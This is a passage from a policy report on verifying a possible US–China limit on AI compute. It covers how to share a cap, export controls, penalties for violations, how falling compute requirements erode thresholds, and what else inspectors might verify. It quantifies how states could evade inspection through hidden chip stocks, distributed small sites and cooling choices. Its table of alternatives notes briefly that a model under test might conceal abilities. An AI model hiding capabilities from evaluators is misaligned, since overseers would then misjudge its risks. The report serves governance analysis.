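Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could conduct verification research that both would trust. A modern version of the Joint Verification Experiment might let each side's engineers install the same taps in the other's data centre, run an agreed mixture of permitted and forbidden jobs, and count the errors. Neither state would have to use a valuable model, because both could train one made for the test.

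However, each side would have a reason to hide any flaw its engineers found in the device, because its intelligence service might want to use the flaw later. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends developing the equipment in the open and offering large rewards to anyone who finds a serious flaw. Independent researchers would then have a reason to publish weaknesses that both governments might prefer to keep secret.

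## Terms the United States and China might accept

A rule that no country may own more than 100,000 AI chips would need less intrusive inspections than most limits, but the United States would not sign it because its companies already own millions. A government will sign an agreement only if it prefers the agreement to having none. When one side is far ahead, whether both would sign depends on how the agreement divides the permitted computing power between them.

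### Sharing out a cap

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Two sites can't represent two countries, but a comparison of companies gives a similar gap. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an IFP estimate that the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad.

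Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 7.

| Rule | United States | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cap of 50 units | 50 | 7, with room to grow to 50 | 7 to 1, falling towards 1 to 1 |
| Both give up half | 50 | 3.5 | 14 to 1 |
| Freeze | 100 | 7 | 14 to 1 |
| No agreement, a year later | 200 | 10 | 20 to 1 |

An equal cap favours China, which gives up nothing and gains time to catch up, while a proportional cut favours the United States, because China would be agreeing in writing to stay behind. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 held Japan to a lower limit in this way. Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each kept, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave.

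A freeze also preserves the American advantage, but it may still be better for China than no agreement. In the last row, the United States is assumed to add 100 units in a year and China 3. This is consistent with another IFP estimate, quoted in Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working*, that if no chips reached China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute made in 2026 as China. As long as China's share of new chips is smaller than its share of existing ones, a freeze stops it falling further behind. This would change if Chinese chip production began to grow faster than American supply. Huawei does not expect to make a chip that matches Nvidia's H200 until late 2027, according to Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*. China therefore has more reason to accept a two-year freeze than a twenty-year one.

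Negotiators could instead apply the same limit to each training run without limiting how many chips each country has. If the largest American site had a million H100s and the largest Chinese site had 70,000, both at 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 29 days at the American site and almost 14 months at the Chinese one. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 3 days at the American site and 41 days at the Chinese one. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would therefore let both countries train the largest permitted model in a reasonable time, and the United States would lose its ability to train far larger ones. It would keep the rest of its advantage, since it could do 14 such runs for every Chinese one and serve many more users.

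This division looks like the easiest to defend in Washington and Beijing, because the text would treat the two countries alike and neither would have to give up chips. But the United States would still give up the use of compute that matters most at the frontier of AI.

### How large a lead is enough

A July 2026 letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked for an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI, a more modest request than a cap. IFP reduces their case to three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would bring serious risks, and having the option to slow down is a good way to address those risks. IFP found empirical support for the first claim but mostly qualitative arguments for the other two.

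On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development. He argued that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, so he wanted tighter export controls and a crackdown on Chinese distillation of American models. Anthropic has argued separately that such measures might let the United States and its allies secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would also help them engage Chinese experts on safety.

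Many American politicians reject a slowdown because they think it would give up the country's lead. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was important to stay ahead. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, an article in the newsletter The Dossier opposing the July letter, argues that no inspector could verify what companies do inside an authoritarian country of China's size, so a pact would slow only the United States. It compares this with the Paris climate agreement, under which the United States promised early emissions cuts while China's emissions could keep rising until about 2030.

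The Dossier's argument assumes that China would never admit inspectors. If China refused them, the United States could simply decline to sign.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down alone and stay ahead. It reports IFP's estimate that a 16-fold advantage in compute should give American developers a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese developers recover about half of it. That leaves roughly the six or seven months that analysts observe. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same amount of time, halving American compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months. Chinese developers would also have fewer new American models to learn from. Three months is about half of the observed lead, however, so the margin is thinner than the 13-month estimate suggests.

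Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington said the United States would be more willing to slow down if it were further ahead, but none could say how far ahead would be enough. Qian thinks the answer depends more on anxiety than on measurements, since Americans keep finding new Chinese advantages to worry about, such as abundant electricity. If no lead is ever large enough, better verification will not make Washington willing to sign.

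### Chinese objections

Within days, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called Amodei's essay "fearmongering", and the Global Times, a nationalistic state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) observe in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that the official attacks overwhelmingly concerned how Amodei and other Americans talk about China and barely touched on slowing down AI.

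Other Chinese commentators doubt American motives. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, presents the two American camps as sharing the aim of containing China. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a reprint of Global Times reporting, quotes the telecoms expert Ma Jihua on AI companies: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade calls the slowdown "a packaged narrative for capital to protect its own interests". Because Ma specializes in telecoms and Li in trade, their remarks are better evidence of the state media's line than of what Chinese AI specialists think.

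In conversation, however, some influential members of China's AI policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that concern about frontier risks was growing and that there was interest in pacing as one response. Sheehan and Zhuang describe the wider community as sceptical, which leaves more room for negotiation than outright rejection would. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic's earlier idea of a conditional pause would require leading developers in both countries to stop under the same conditions, with effective verification.

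Beijing's own documents cover some of the same dangers. China published a new version of its AI safety framework in September, with sections on autonomous agents, cyberattacks and systems that might improve themselves, according to Enikos' *Κίνα*, a Greek summary of a Guardian report. In the same report, an analyst at the research firm Omdia said Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to make the American advantage permanent.

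In July, China launched its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai with 29 founding members. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reports that they include Russia and Brazil, but not the United States, Britain or the European Union. But China did join Western governments in signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a British summit in 2023.

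### A trade or parallel steps

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", and to drop that threat in exchange for a slowdown by both countries. The obvious way to throttle China is to limit the chips it can buy or rent. On this view, the American lead is valuable partly because Washington can bargain with it. Amodei wants to keep the lead as large as possible, which a negotiator can't promise to do while also bargaining with it.

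Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, opposes trading chips for safety measures. If China offered the measures only to get chips, Sheehan would walk away, because a government that concedes half-heartedly will not do the work well. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible at present, and proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce risks for its own reasons while officials and researchers exchanged warnings and methods of testing models. For example, they would share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, even with an adversary.

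That objection is strong for safety research, which depends on people trying hard, but weaker for a compute limit, because inspectors can count chips whatever a government's motives for declaring them. Parallel steps also do little to bring about measures that a state would take only if its rival took them too. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a possible bonus and accepts that the parallel approach might not be enough.

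Chatham House, a British think tank, doubts that either government could accept an enforceable agreement today. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it has no incentive to let a treaty constrain them. China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Chatham House thinks lasting cooperation may come only in response to a crisis.

The American half of this argument overlooks that US law can't regulate a developer in Beijing. A US government that feared a Chinese system would therefore gain something from a treaty. The Chinese half is an objection to inspectors who see everything. A facility that both states trusted and that released only a verdict might answer that objection, if engineers could make it secure enough.

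### Chip controls as leverage

Export controls give Washington something to offer, but they also support the Chinese view that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back. A rule the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 does both. Chinese companies had been renting time on advanced American chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around existing restrictions this way.

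Suppliers now need a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would take 39 days to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts using them for Chinese customers above the threshold.

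Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that BIS filed the rule on 16 November and that it took effect on 19 November. President Trump and President Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen that day. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. Some early reports, including The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, said instead that the rule took effect as soon as the government issued it.

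An offer to relax the rule would be worth something to Chinese developers. The rule could also help with verification, because BIS expects suppliers to keep records of data centres' checks on who owns their customers. But only Washington receives these records, and Beijing has no say over how they are used.

The United States and China have bargained over export controls before. In November 2025, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies. In exchange, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, China suspended new controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The exchange shows that such bargains are possible, but also that China can make threats of its own. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout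 of Nvidia's spygate* reports that Trump backed down from the 2025 trade war after effective Chinese retaliation. Throttling could provoke more retaliation before it led to a deal.

Phillips-Robins suggested in December 2025 that Washington sell H200 chips to China in limited numbers and use each shipment as leverage. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a seller's shipments of such a chip to China may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. China has shown little interest so far. Bessent said in November that there had been few Chinese orders for the H200, and Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a blog post that draws on press reports, says Beijing told companies to pause their orders and buy Chinese chips. If China depends less on American chips, it will concede less to have the controls lifted.

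American politics may also keep export controls out of a deal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with 50,000 chips unaccounted for. GZERO Media expects Congress to add more export controls to the annual defence bill. If Congress writes the controls into law, a president can no longer promise to remove them.

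### What the two governments have agreed

| Talks | What the governments agreed | State of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing binding; they held their first official dialogue on AI | Ended with the change of US administration |
| Lima, late 2024 | People should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | A political statement with no means of checking |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To start a new official dialogue on AI | Beijing announced it; Washington had issued no matching statement by July |
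| Washington, September 2026 | The AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, as the US announced them | The channel was not working by mid-November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People should take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's account; no written text |

None of this limits compute. Neither government has promised to declare its chips, cap its training runs or admit the other's inspectors.

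The last two rows have few details. Bessent and the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, discussed the incident channel in September. It is meant to keep an AI accident or a misunderstanding from becoming a security crisis. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported shortly before the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent had said the two sides would use the Shenzhen talks to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

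After the talks in Shenzhen, Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He also said the agreement would not affect the two countries' competition in AI, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Voice of America found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Even with a written text, each country would find it nearly impossible to verify who took part in the other's military decisions.

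Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies a practical obstacle to going further, which is that in both governments the people who know how to evaluate AI models are separate from the agencies with authority. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models only under voluntary arrangements and can't block a release. China has no single body with clear responsibility for evaluating frontier risks. Asia Society expects at least one to two years of work to produce a mix of technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures, and doubts there will be a single arms-control treaty.

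IFP mostly recommends preparing for a possible agreement. It wants CAISI and industry to lead a consortium that would build test equipment, run prize competitions and construct a fully verifiable data centre. Two federal research agencies would fund further work, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor other countries' compute without their cooperation. The United States would also use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures.

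IFP proposes a form of pacing that is looser than a compute cap. Governments would specify which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous above a certain level, and encourage companies to move resources to safety work or to wider use of existing models. AI could still improve faster than it does today. Rivals might find this policy easier to accept than a cap but harder to check, because inspectors would have to distinguish dangerous research from useful research on the same chips. IFP also wants stricter chip controls and a longer American lead, and Chinese officials objected to the same combination in Amodei's essay.

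The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that the two governments need a shared interest in talks more than they need trust. It warns that important groups may ignore the idea of pacing until at least one government treats it as a real possibility.

### Responding to a violation

The United States and China have not yet agreed on penalties for cheating, so negotiators would have to design ones large enough to deter it. The response would need to fit the evidence. An odd power reading might justify questions and an extra inspection, while a few hundred missing chips might lead inspectors to seal the site until the owner accounted for them. If a forbidden training run were confirmed, the other state could restore trade restrictions, resume its own training or leave the agreement. Some strategists also propose sabotaging the data centre involved, which could start a war.

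China would fear the end of the agreement more than the United States would. In the example where the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 7, the United States could return to racing with about 14 times as much. China would therefore want some penalty for American cheating besides the threat to leave, and withholding rare earths is one of the few it could impose. The two countries could agree on penalties beforehand, so that each knew the consequences of a violation.

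An agreement also has to settle who decides whether a violation has occurred. Under the MIRI draft, the accused state could use its veto to block a response by the Executive Council. The UN Security Council has the same problem, since the United States and China both have vetoes there. If each government judges for itself, nobody can block a response, but every accusation becomes one state's word against another's, as happened with the INF Treaty.

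Chatham House sees a wider breakdown in states' ability to agree on facts, and warns that enforcement "becomes impossible when compliance itself is continually contested". Some kinds of evidence would be easier to contest than others. China would have to trust American intelligence to accept an American satellite image or an informant's report. But if a training record failed when inspectors re-ran it, experts from both countries could repeat the test in a jointly trusted facility.

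Negotiators could let a technical panel decide whether a party had broken the limits and leave the response to governments. The panel's findings could stand unless both sides voted to reject them. The World Trade Organization adopts its dispute rulings on a similar principle, but the United States blocked appointments to its appeals body until that body could no longer hear cases. An AI agreement would need a panel that could keep working if one party refused to appoint members.

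The panel would also have to work quickly. If breakout took six months and inspectors needed three to find a violation, a panel that deliberated for four would finish a month after breakout. The parties could set a deadline of a few weeks, after which the accusing state could resume some of its own paused training. A state could then use a false accusation as an excuse to race, so it should have to show the panel its evidence before resuming.

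## How long a compute limit would keep its meaning

A limit on compute is useful only while a dangerous system needs more compute than a state can hide. Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer operations, so a cap that is strict enough when governments sign it may later allow the systems they wanted to prevent. It may also become possible to build such systems at a hidden site that was once too small to matter.

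### The halving time

Suppose that training a model with a certain ability takes C₀ operations today, and that better algorithms halve this requirement every d years. After t years, the training takes

C(t) = C₀ / 2^(t/d).

If the compute needed for a task halves every year, a task that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need about 3 × 10^24 after five years, a 32-fold reduction. If it halves every two years, the task will still need almost 2 × 10^25 FLOP by then. If it halves every five months, the task will need only about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in about six weeks.

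To measure d, researchers have to decide when two models are equally capable, which is hard because developers replace benchmarks once models have solved them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into one scale to compare models that never took the same test.

The cleanest recent measurement comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the time has fallen from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold improvement in 82 steps. That is five halvings in roughly two years, so d is about five months. Some of the improvement came from software that keeps the chips busier, which saves time without reducing the number of operations but would still help a secret project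 that was short of chips.

Results from small models may not apply to large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves almost no compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Estimates of d can therefore differ because researchers measured at different scales. Such techniques would also help a small secret run less than a large legal one.

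Halving times calculated from benchmark scores can be much shorter. Some calculations imply that the compute needed to reach a given score falls 16- to 26-fold a year, which makes d about three months. These figures probably overstate algorithmic progress, because developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks or trained them on the test questions. At that rate, in five years a single H100 could do in three days a task that now needs 10^26 FLOP, which is hard to believe. For planning, five months seems a reasonable fast case and one year a slower one, but neither is a firm estimate for frontier training.

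A fixed compute threshold can become outdated. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). President Biden's 2023 reporting threshold, which was above almost every model at the time, would not have covered them.

### METR's calculation from OpenAI's data

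In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the initial stage of training that comes before reinforcement learning. The measure is called pretraining loss, or log-perplexity:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i.

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, the geometric average of the probability given to the correct token rose from about 40 to 47 per cent.

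METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated that pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The data cover 13 models, tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training.

This doesn't mean that the compute needed for a given ability is falling seven times as fast, because more chips also reduce the loss and OpenAI did not say how much compute each model took. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute.

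The earlier rate was also unusually slow. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The LessWrong user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, some of the acceleration is a delayed gain that OpenAI can't repeat.

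Even if analysts knew the training compute, they would also need to know the lowest loss any model could reach, which is above zero because some of the text is unpredictable. Suppose each doubling of effective compute (chips and better algorithms combined) removes 5 per cent of the loss above this floor. If the floor is 0.5, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 470 times as much effective compute. If the floor is 0.3, it takes only about 45 times as much. If OpenAI had used 20 times as many operations, better algorithms would account for the remaining factor of about 24 in the first case and about 2 in the second. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI says it doesn't know the real floor.

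METR's result does show that forecasts based on the slow years before 2026 are unsafe. The formula assumes a constant d, but AI may shorten d by doing more of the research. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that METR has separately estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on certain tasks, and that AI's growing role in research could explain about 80 per cent of the acceleration. OpenAI thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If d were one year for two years and then six months for three, a task that initially needed 10^26 FLOP would need 4 × 10^23 after five years, an eighth of what it would need if d stayed at one year.

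### The enforcement breaking point

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten define an enforcement breaking point as the compute threshold at which a measure stops working. They find no such point for monitoring declared chips, because inspectors can cut the power to the whole site as a last resort. But monitoring becomes more expensive as more states and companies become able to break the rules.

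Searching for hidden chips would fail first, at around 10,000 H100-equivalents, or between 10,000 and 100,000 for concealed sites. Tracking new chips would fail later, and only if secret chip factories became feasible.

The halving formula turns these sizes into dates. If a state's hidden chips can do H operations before anyone finds them, the time until they can produce the dangerous system is

t = d × log₂(C₀/H).

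The table assumes a system that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today and a secret run of ninety days at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Hidden H100s | Time if d is one year | Time if d is five months |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 10,000 | 5.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 100,000 | 1.7 years | 8 months |

Doubling the number of hidden chips, or the length of the run, brings the date forward by d. The starting requirement matters more. If the system took only 10^26 FLOP today and d were one year, 10,000 hidden chips could train it after 1.7 years, and 100,000 could do so immediately.

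Smaller sites also leave inspectors with more buildings to rule out. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 MW. These estimates exclude ordinary businesses that use as much electricity.

### Pressures besides better pretraining

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that AI laws largely assumed more pretraining would produce better models, just as companies were turning to longer reasoning during inference. Caputo also saw signs that pretraining was reaching its limits, but OpenAI's 2026 results have made that observation out of date. The warning about the laws still applies, because a cap on training doesn't limit how long a model reasons.

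Heavy inference would hold back a secret project, though, because the project needs chips every time it uses the model. A state with 10,000 hidden chips could run far fewer copies than a rival with millions. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that recent progress probably didn't depend on very heavy inference, which would make this protection weaker.

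Reinforcement learning has improved models without improving their pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A cap that counted only pretraining compute would miss this gain.

It is hard to tell how much each method contributed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* says that more inference, more reinforcement learning and reasoning models all arrived within a few months of each other. A fourth measure, based on a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Some of the gain may also be temporary. A comment on *Thoughts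 on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that developers were raising reinforcement learning compute to the level of pretraining compute, which they can do only once. The commenter thought this would bring the longer trend forward by less than a year.

Training across distant sites becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. A 16-chip site can do about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in ninety days, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 2,000 such sites, even if slow connections did not reduce efficiency. If each site has a one in a thousand chance of exposure in a year, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will be found. Once the compute needed for the same result has halved five times, 63 sites would be enough, and they would probably escape notice. Better methods for training over slow connections might also let a cheat use consumer graphics cards, which a count of AI chips would not include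 and which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

Distillation from stronger models mainly helps states that are behind, so d is shorter for them than for the leader. Governments could slow distillation by restricting access to the strongest models, but they can't recall outputs that are already public.

Faster chips add to the effect of better algorithms. If chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability each year, the electrical power needed for that ability halves about every seven months. A secret project would benefit from faster chips only if it could get them past the inspectors who track new chips.

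### Ways to slow the decline

Research on algorithms also requires compute. Researchers have to test ideas, and techniques that work only at large scale need large tests. Researchers also increasingly use AI agents, which need more chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices, and that agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A cap on a country's total compute could therefore lengthen d. If it doubled d from one year to two, 10,000 hidden chips would need ten years instead of five to train the system in the table.

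A cap only on large training runs would do much less. In late November, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Lorica reports Anthropic's similar concern that developers could use the time gained by a pretraining limit to find better ways to train.

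Small experiments can be useful at the frontier. The NanoGPT speedrun uses eight H100s, half the number that the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored sites. Muon, a method for adjusting weights developed in the speedrun, was later used to train the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. METR estimated that each 1 per cent of speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500, although METR considers the figure very uncertain, according to The Decoder. At that rate, the work for the speedrun's entire 33-fold speed-up would have cost less than $1 million.

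Governments could restrict research that reduces compute needs, but inspectors would have to examine experiments on a few chips, and perhaps researchers' notes and conversations. They would also have to distinguish forbidden work from ordinary computer science. This would expose more secrets than checking a large training run, and a state could hide a small research team more easily than a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much a research ban would slow the fall in compute needs. Restricting publication would be less intrusive. It would stop a secret project from using its rivals' discoveries, but not from making its own.

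Lowering the threshold is simpler in principle. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company has recommended since June 2026 that American rules for large developers apply from 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. A tenfold cut makes up for 3.3 years of progress if d is one year, and for 17 months if d is five months. By contrast, Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

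Setting a low threshold at the start gives a larger margin. A system that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 6.6 years to fit under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 if the compute needed halves every year, or 2.8 years if it halves every five months. But lowering the legal limit doesn't help inspectors find smaller sites. It mainly restricts declared chips, which were already the easiest to control.

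The larger legal stock of chips could instead help defenders prepare. If monitored projects develop a dangerous ability years before a secret project can, defenders can use that time to fix vulnerable software or improve defences against disease. This works best under an agreement like Plan A, because under a complete halt nobody would have studied the new system before the cheat built it. Even with a long warning, some attacks may remain easier to carry out than to stop.

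### Years of delay and permanent control

To make a limit permanent, inspectors would have to reduce the hidden stock at least as fast as algorithms reduced the compute needed. Wear would help if no new chips reached hidden sites. If failures halved the hidden stock every four years and d were one year, a state that started with 10,000 hidden chips would need 6.7 years to reach the system in the table, instead of five. The limit would still fail eventually, unless progress in algorithms slowed sharply or the ability had some minimum compute requirement. Nobody knows whether such a minimum exists, or how high it would be.

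A delay of several years could still be worthwhile if governments used it to make AI safer or to build defences. But verification has to be ready early in that period. New chip features might take 5.5 to 8 years, which is about as long as Ansari expects chip production to stay concentrated enough for them to work. That is also longer than 10,000 hidden chips would need in either column of the table. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely, for most of its useful life, on inspectors and on devices attached to existing chips.

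Negotiators could also set dates for reviewing the threshold, instead of waiting for evidence that it had failed. Annual reviews might be too infrequent. If d is five months, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about five between reviews.

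## Whether anything could replace compute as the thing verified

If limits on compute may lose their meaning within a few years, governments will eventually need something else to verify. One argument holds that they would have nothing ready. It has four steps:

1. Rival states will accept serious limits on frontier AI only if each can check the other without relying on its word.
2. Such checks need something physical that inspectors can measure and that a state can't easily hide or copy.
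3. Computing power fits this description.
4. Nothing else that goes into frontier AI, or comes out of it, fits as well.

Scher and Thiergart say agreements will benefit if governments can verify compliance "rather than relying on goodwill". *Verification for International AI Governance* adds that an agreement will probably have little effect if nobody can detect violations. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, give the example of JD Vance, the US vice-president. When an interviewer asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of AI became intolerable, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

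Sastry and colleagues contrast chips, which are physical, with data, algorithms and trained models, which they call "easily shareable, non-rivalrous intangible goods". Non-rivalrous means that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Heim and Wiblin (2023) similarly note in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* that anyone can copy a file from a hard drive, but two people can't use the same chip at once.

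None of these works reaches the full conclusion. Sastry and colleagues claim only that compute is "a particularly effective point of intervention" compared with data and algorithms. They also admit that their focus on deep learning, which uses an unusually large amount of compute, biases them towards thinking compute is important. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could catch up. But that was an argument for refusing to sell chips, which the US can do without inspecting anything in China.

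The fact that chips are physical doesn't sufficiently justify verifying compute rather than something else. A cryptographic proof isn't physical, yet it could convince a rival state that a declared training run followed the rules. To rule out undeclared runs, though, the verifier needs a quantity with a known total, which chip-hours have and ideas and files don't.

*Verification for International AI Governance* argues that hardware will probably stay relevant however AI methods change, because AI has to run on something. That is true, but if home computers with ordinary graphics cards were enough to build a dangerous system, inspectors could no longer keep track of the hardware.

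### Algorithms, data, researchers and electricity

Baker and colleagues rate the resources behind AI by how specific they are to large-scale AI and how much physical space they take up. Compute rates well on both. Algorithms are about as specialised but take up almost no space. Electricity needs large power plants, but nearly everyone uses it. The ratings are judgements. They don't cover everything a verifier might watch, so the table compares a wider set of alternatives.

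| What the verifier watches | What the prover could withhold | Whether it must still know where the chips are |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Any code or idea it prefers not to show | Yes, to see which code runs |
| Training data | A second dataset | Yes, to match the data to a run |
| Researchers | What they are working on | No, but it can't tell how much they have built |
| Electricity | Honest records, or power from private generators | Yes, since the aim is to find chips |
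| Tests of finished models | Other models, or abilities a model conceals | Yes, to know which models exist |
| Evaluators inside companies | Projects somewhere else | Yes, to know if they are missing a site |
| Whistleblowers | Secrets known only to a small, loyal team | No |
| Deployed systems | Anything it uses only internally | No, but the evidence may come too late |

An important algorithm can appear without any unusual activity for inspectors to notice. According to Sastry and colleagues, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, using about as much data and compute as earlier work. A state could write a banned algorithm on a laptop, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding it only once it ran on a large cluster.

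Data is almost as easy to hide. A training text of 15 trillion tokens, stored at four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes and fits on three large hard drives. Developers also use similar text for smaller models, so finding a copy would prove little.

Researchers are harder to hide because frontier models have needed so many of them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. A verifier might notice if well-known specialists stopped publishing or moved to a military institute. But other people can learn the skills, and a change of job doesn't show whether a training run has begun. AI is also taking over more of the research, so future projects may need fewer people.

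Inspectors can use electricity and water consumption to find a data centre, but they would still need to count its chips. Evaporative cooling takes roughly 1,800 to 2,900 litres of water an hour for each megawatt, so a 10 MW site would need at least 18,000 litres an hour. A state that wanted to avoid attention could instead install chillers, which use no water but more electricity.

### Testing the finished model

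Testing what a model can do fits the purpose of an agreement better than counting operations. If a model can help design a weapon, it doesn't matter much how many FLOP its training took. Scher and Thiergart say an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous AI unless both sides had approved a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They used compute thresholds as a proxy because the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough to say what a safety case should contain.

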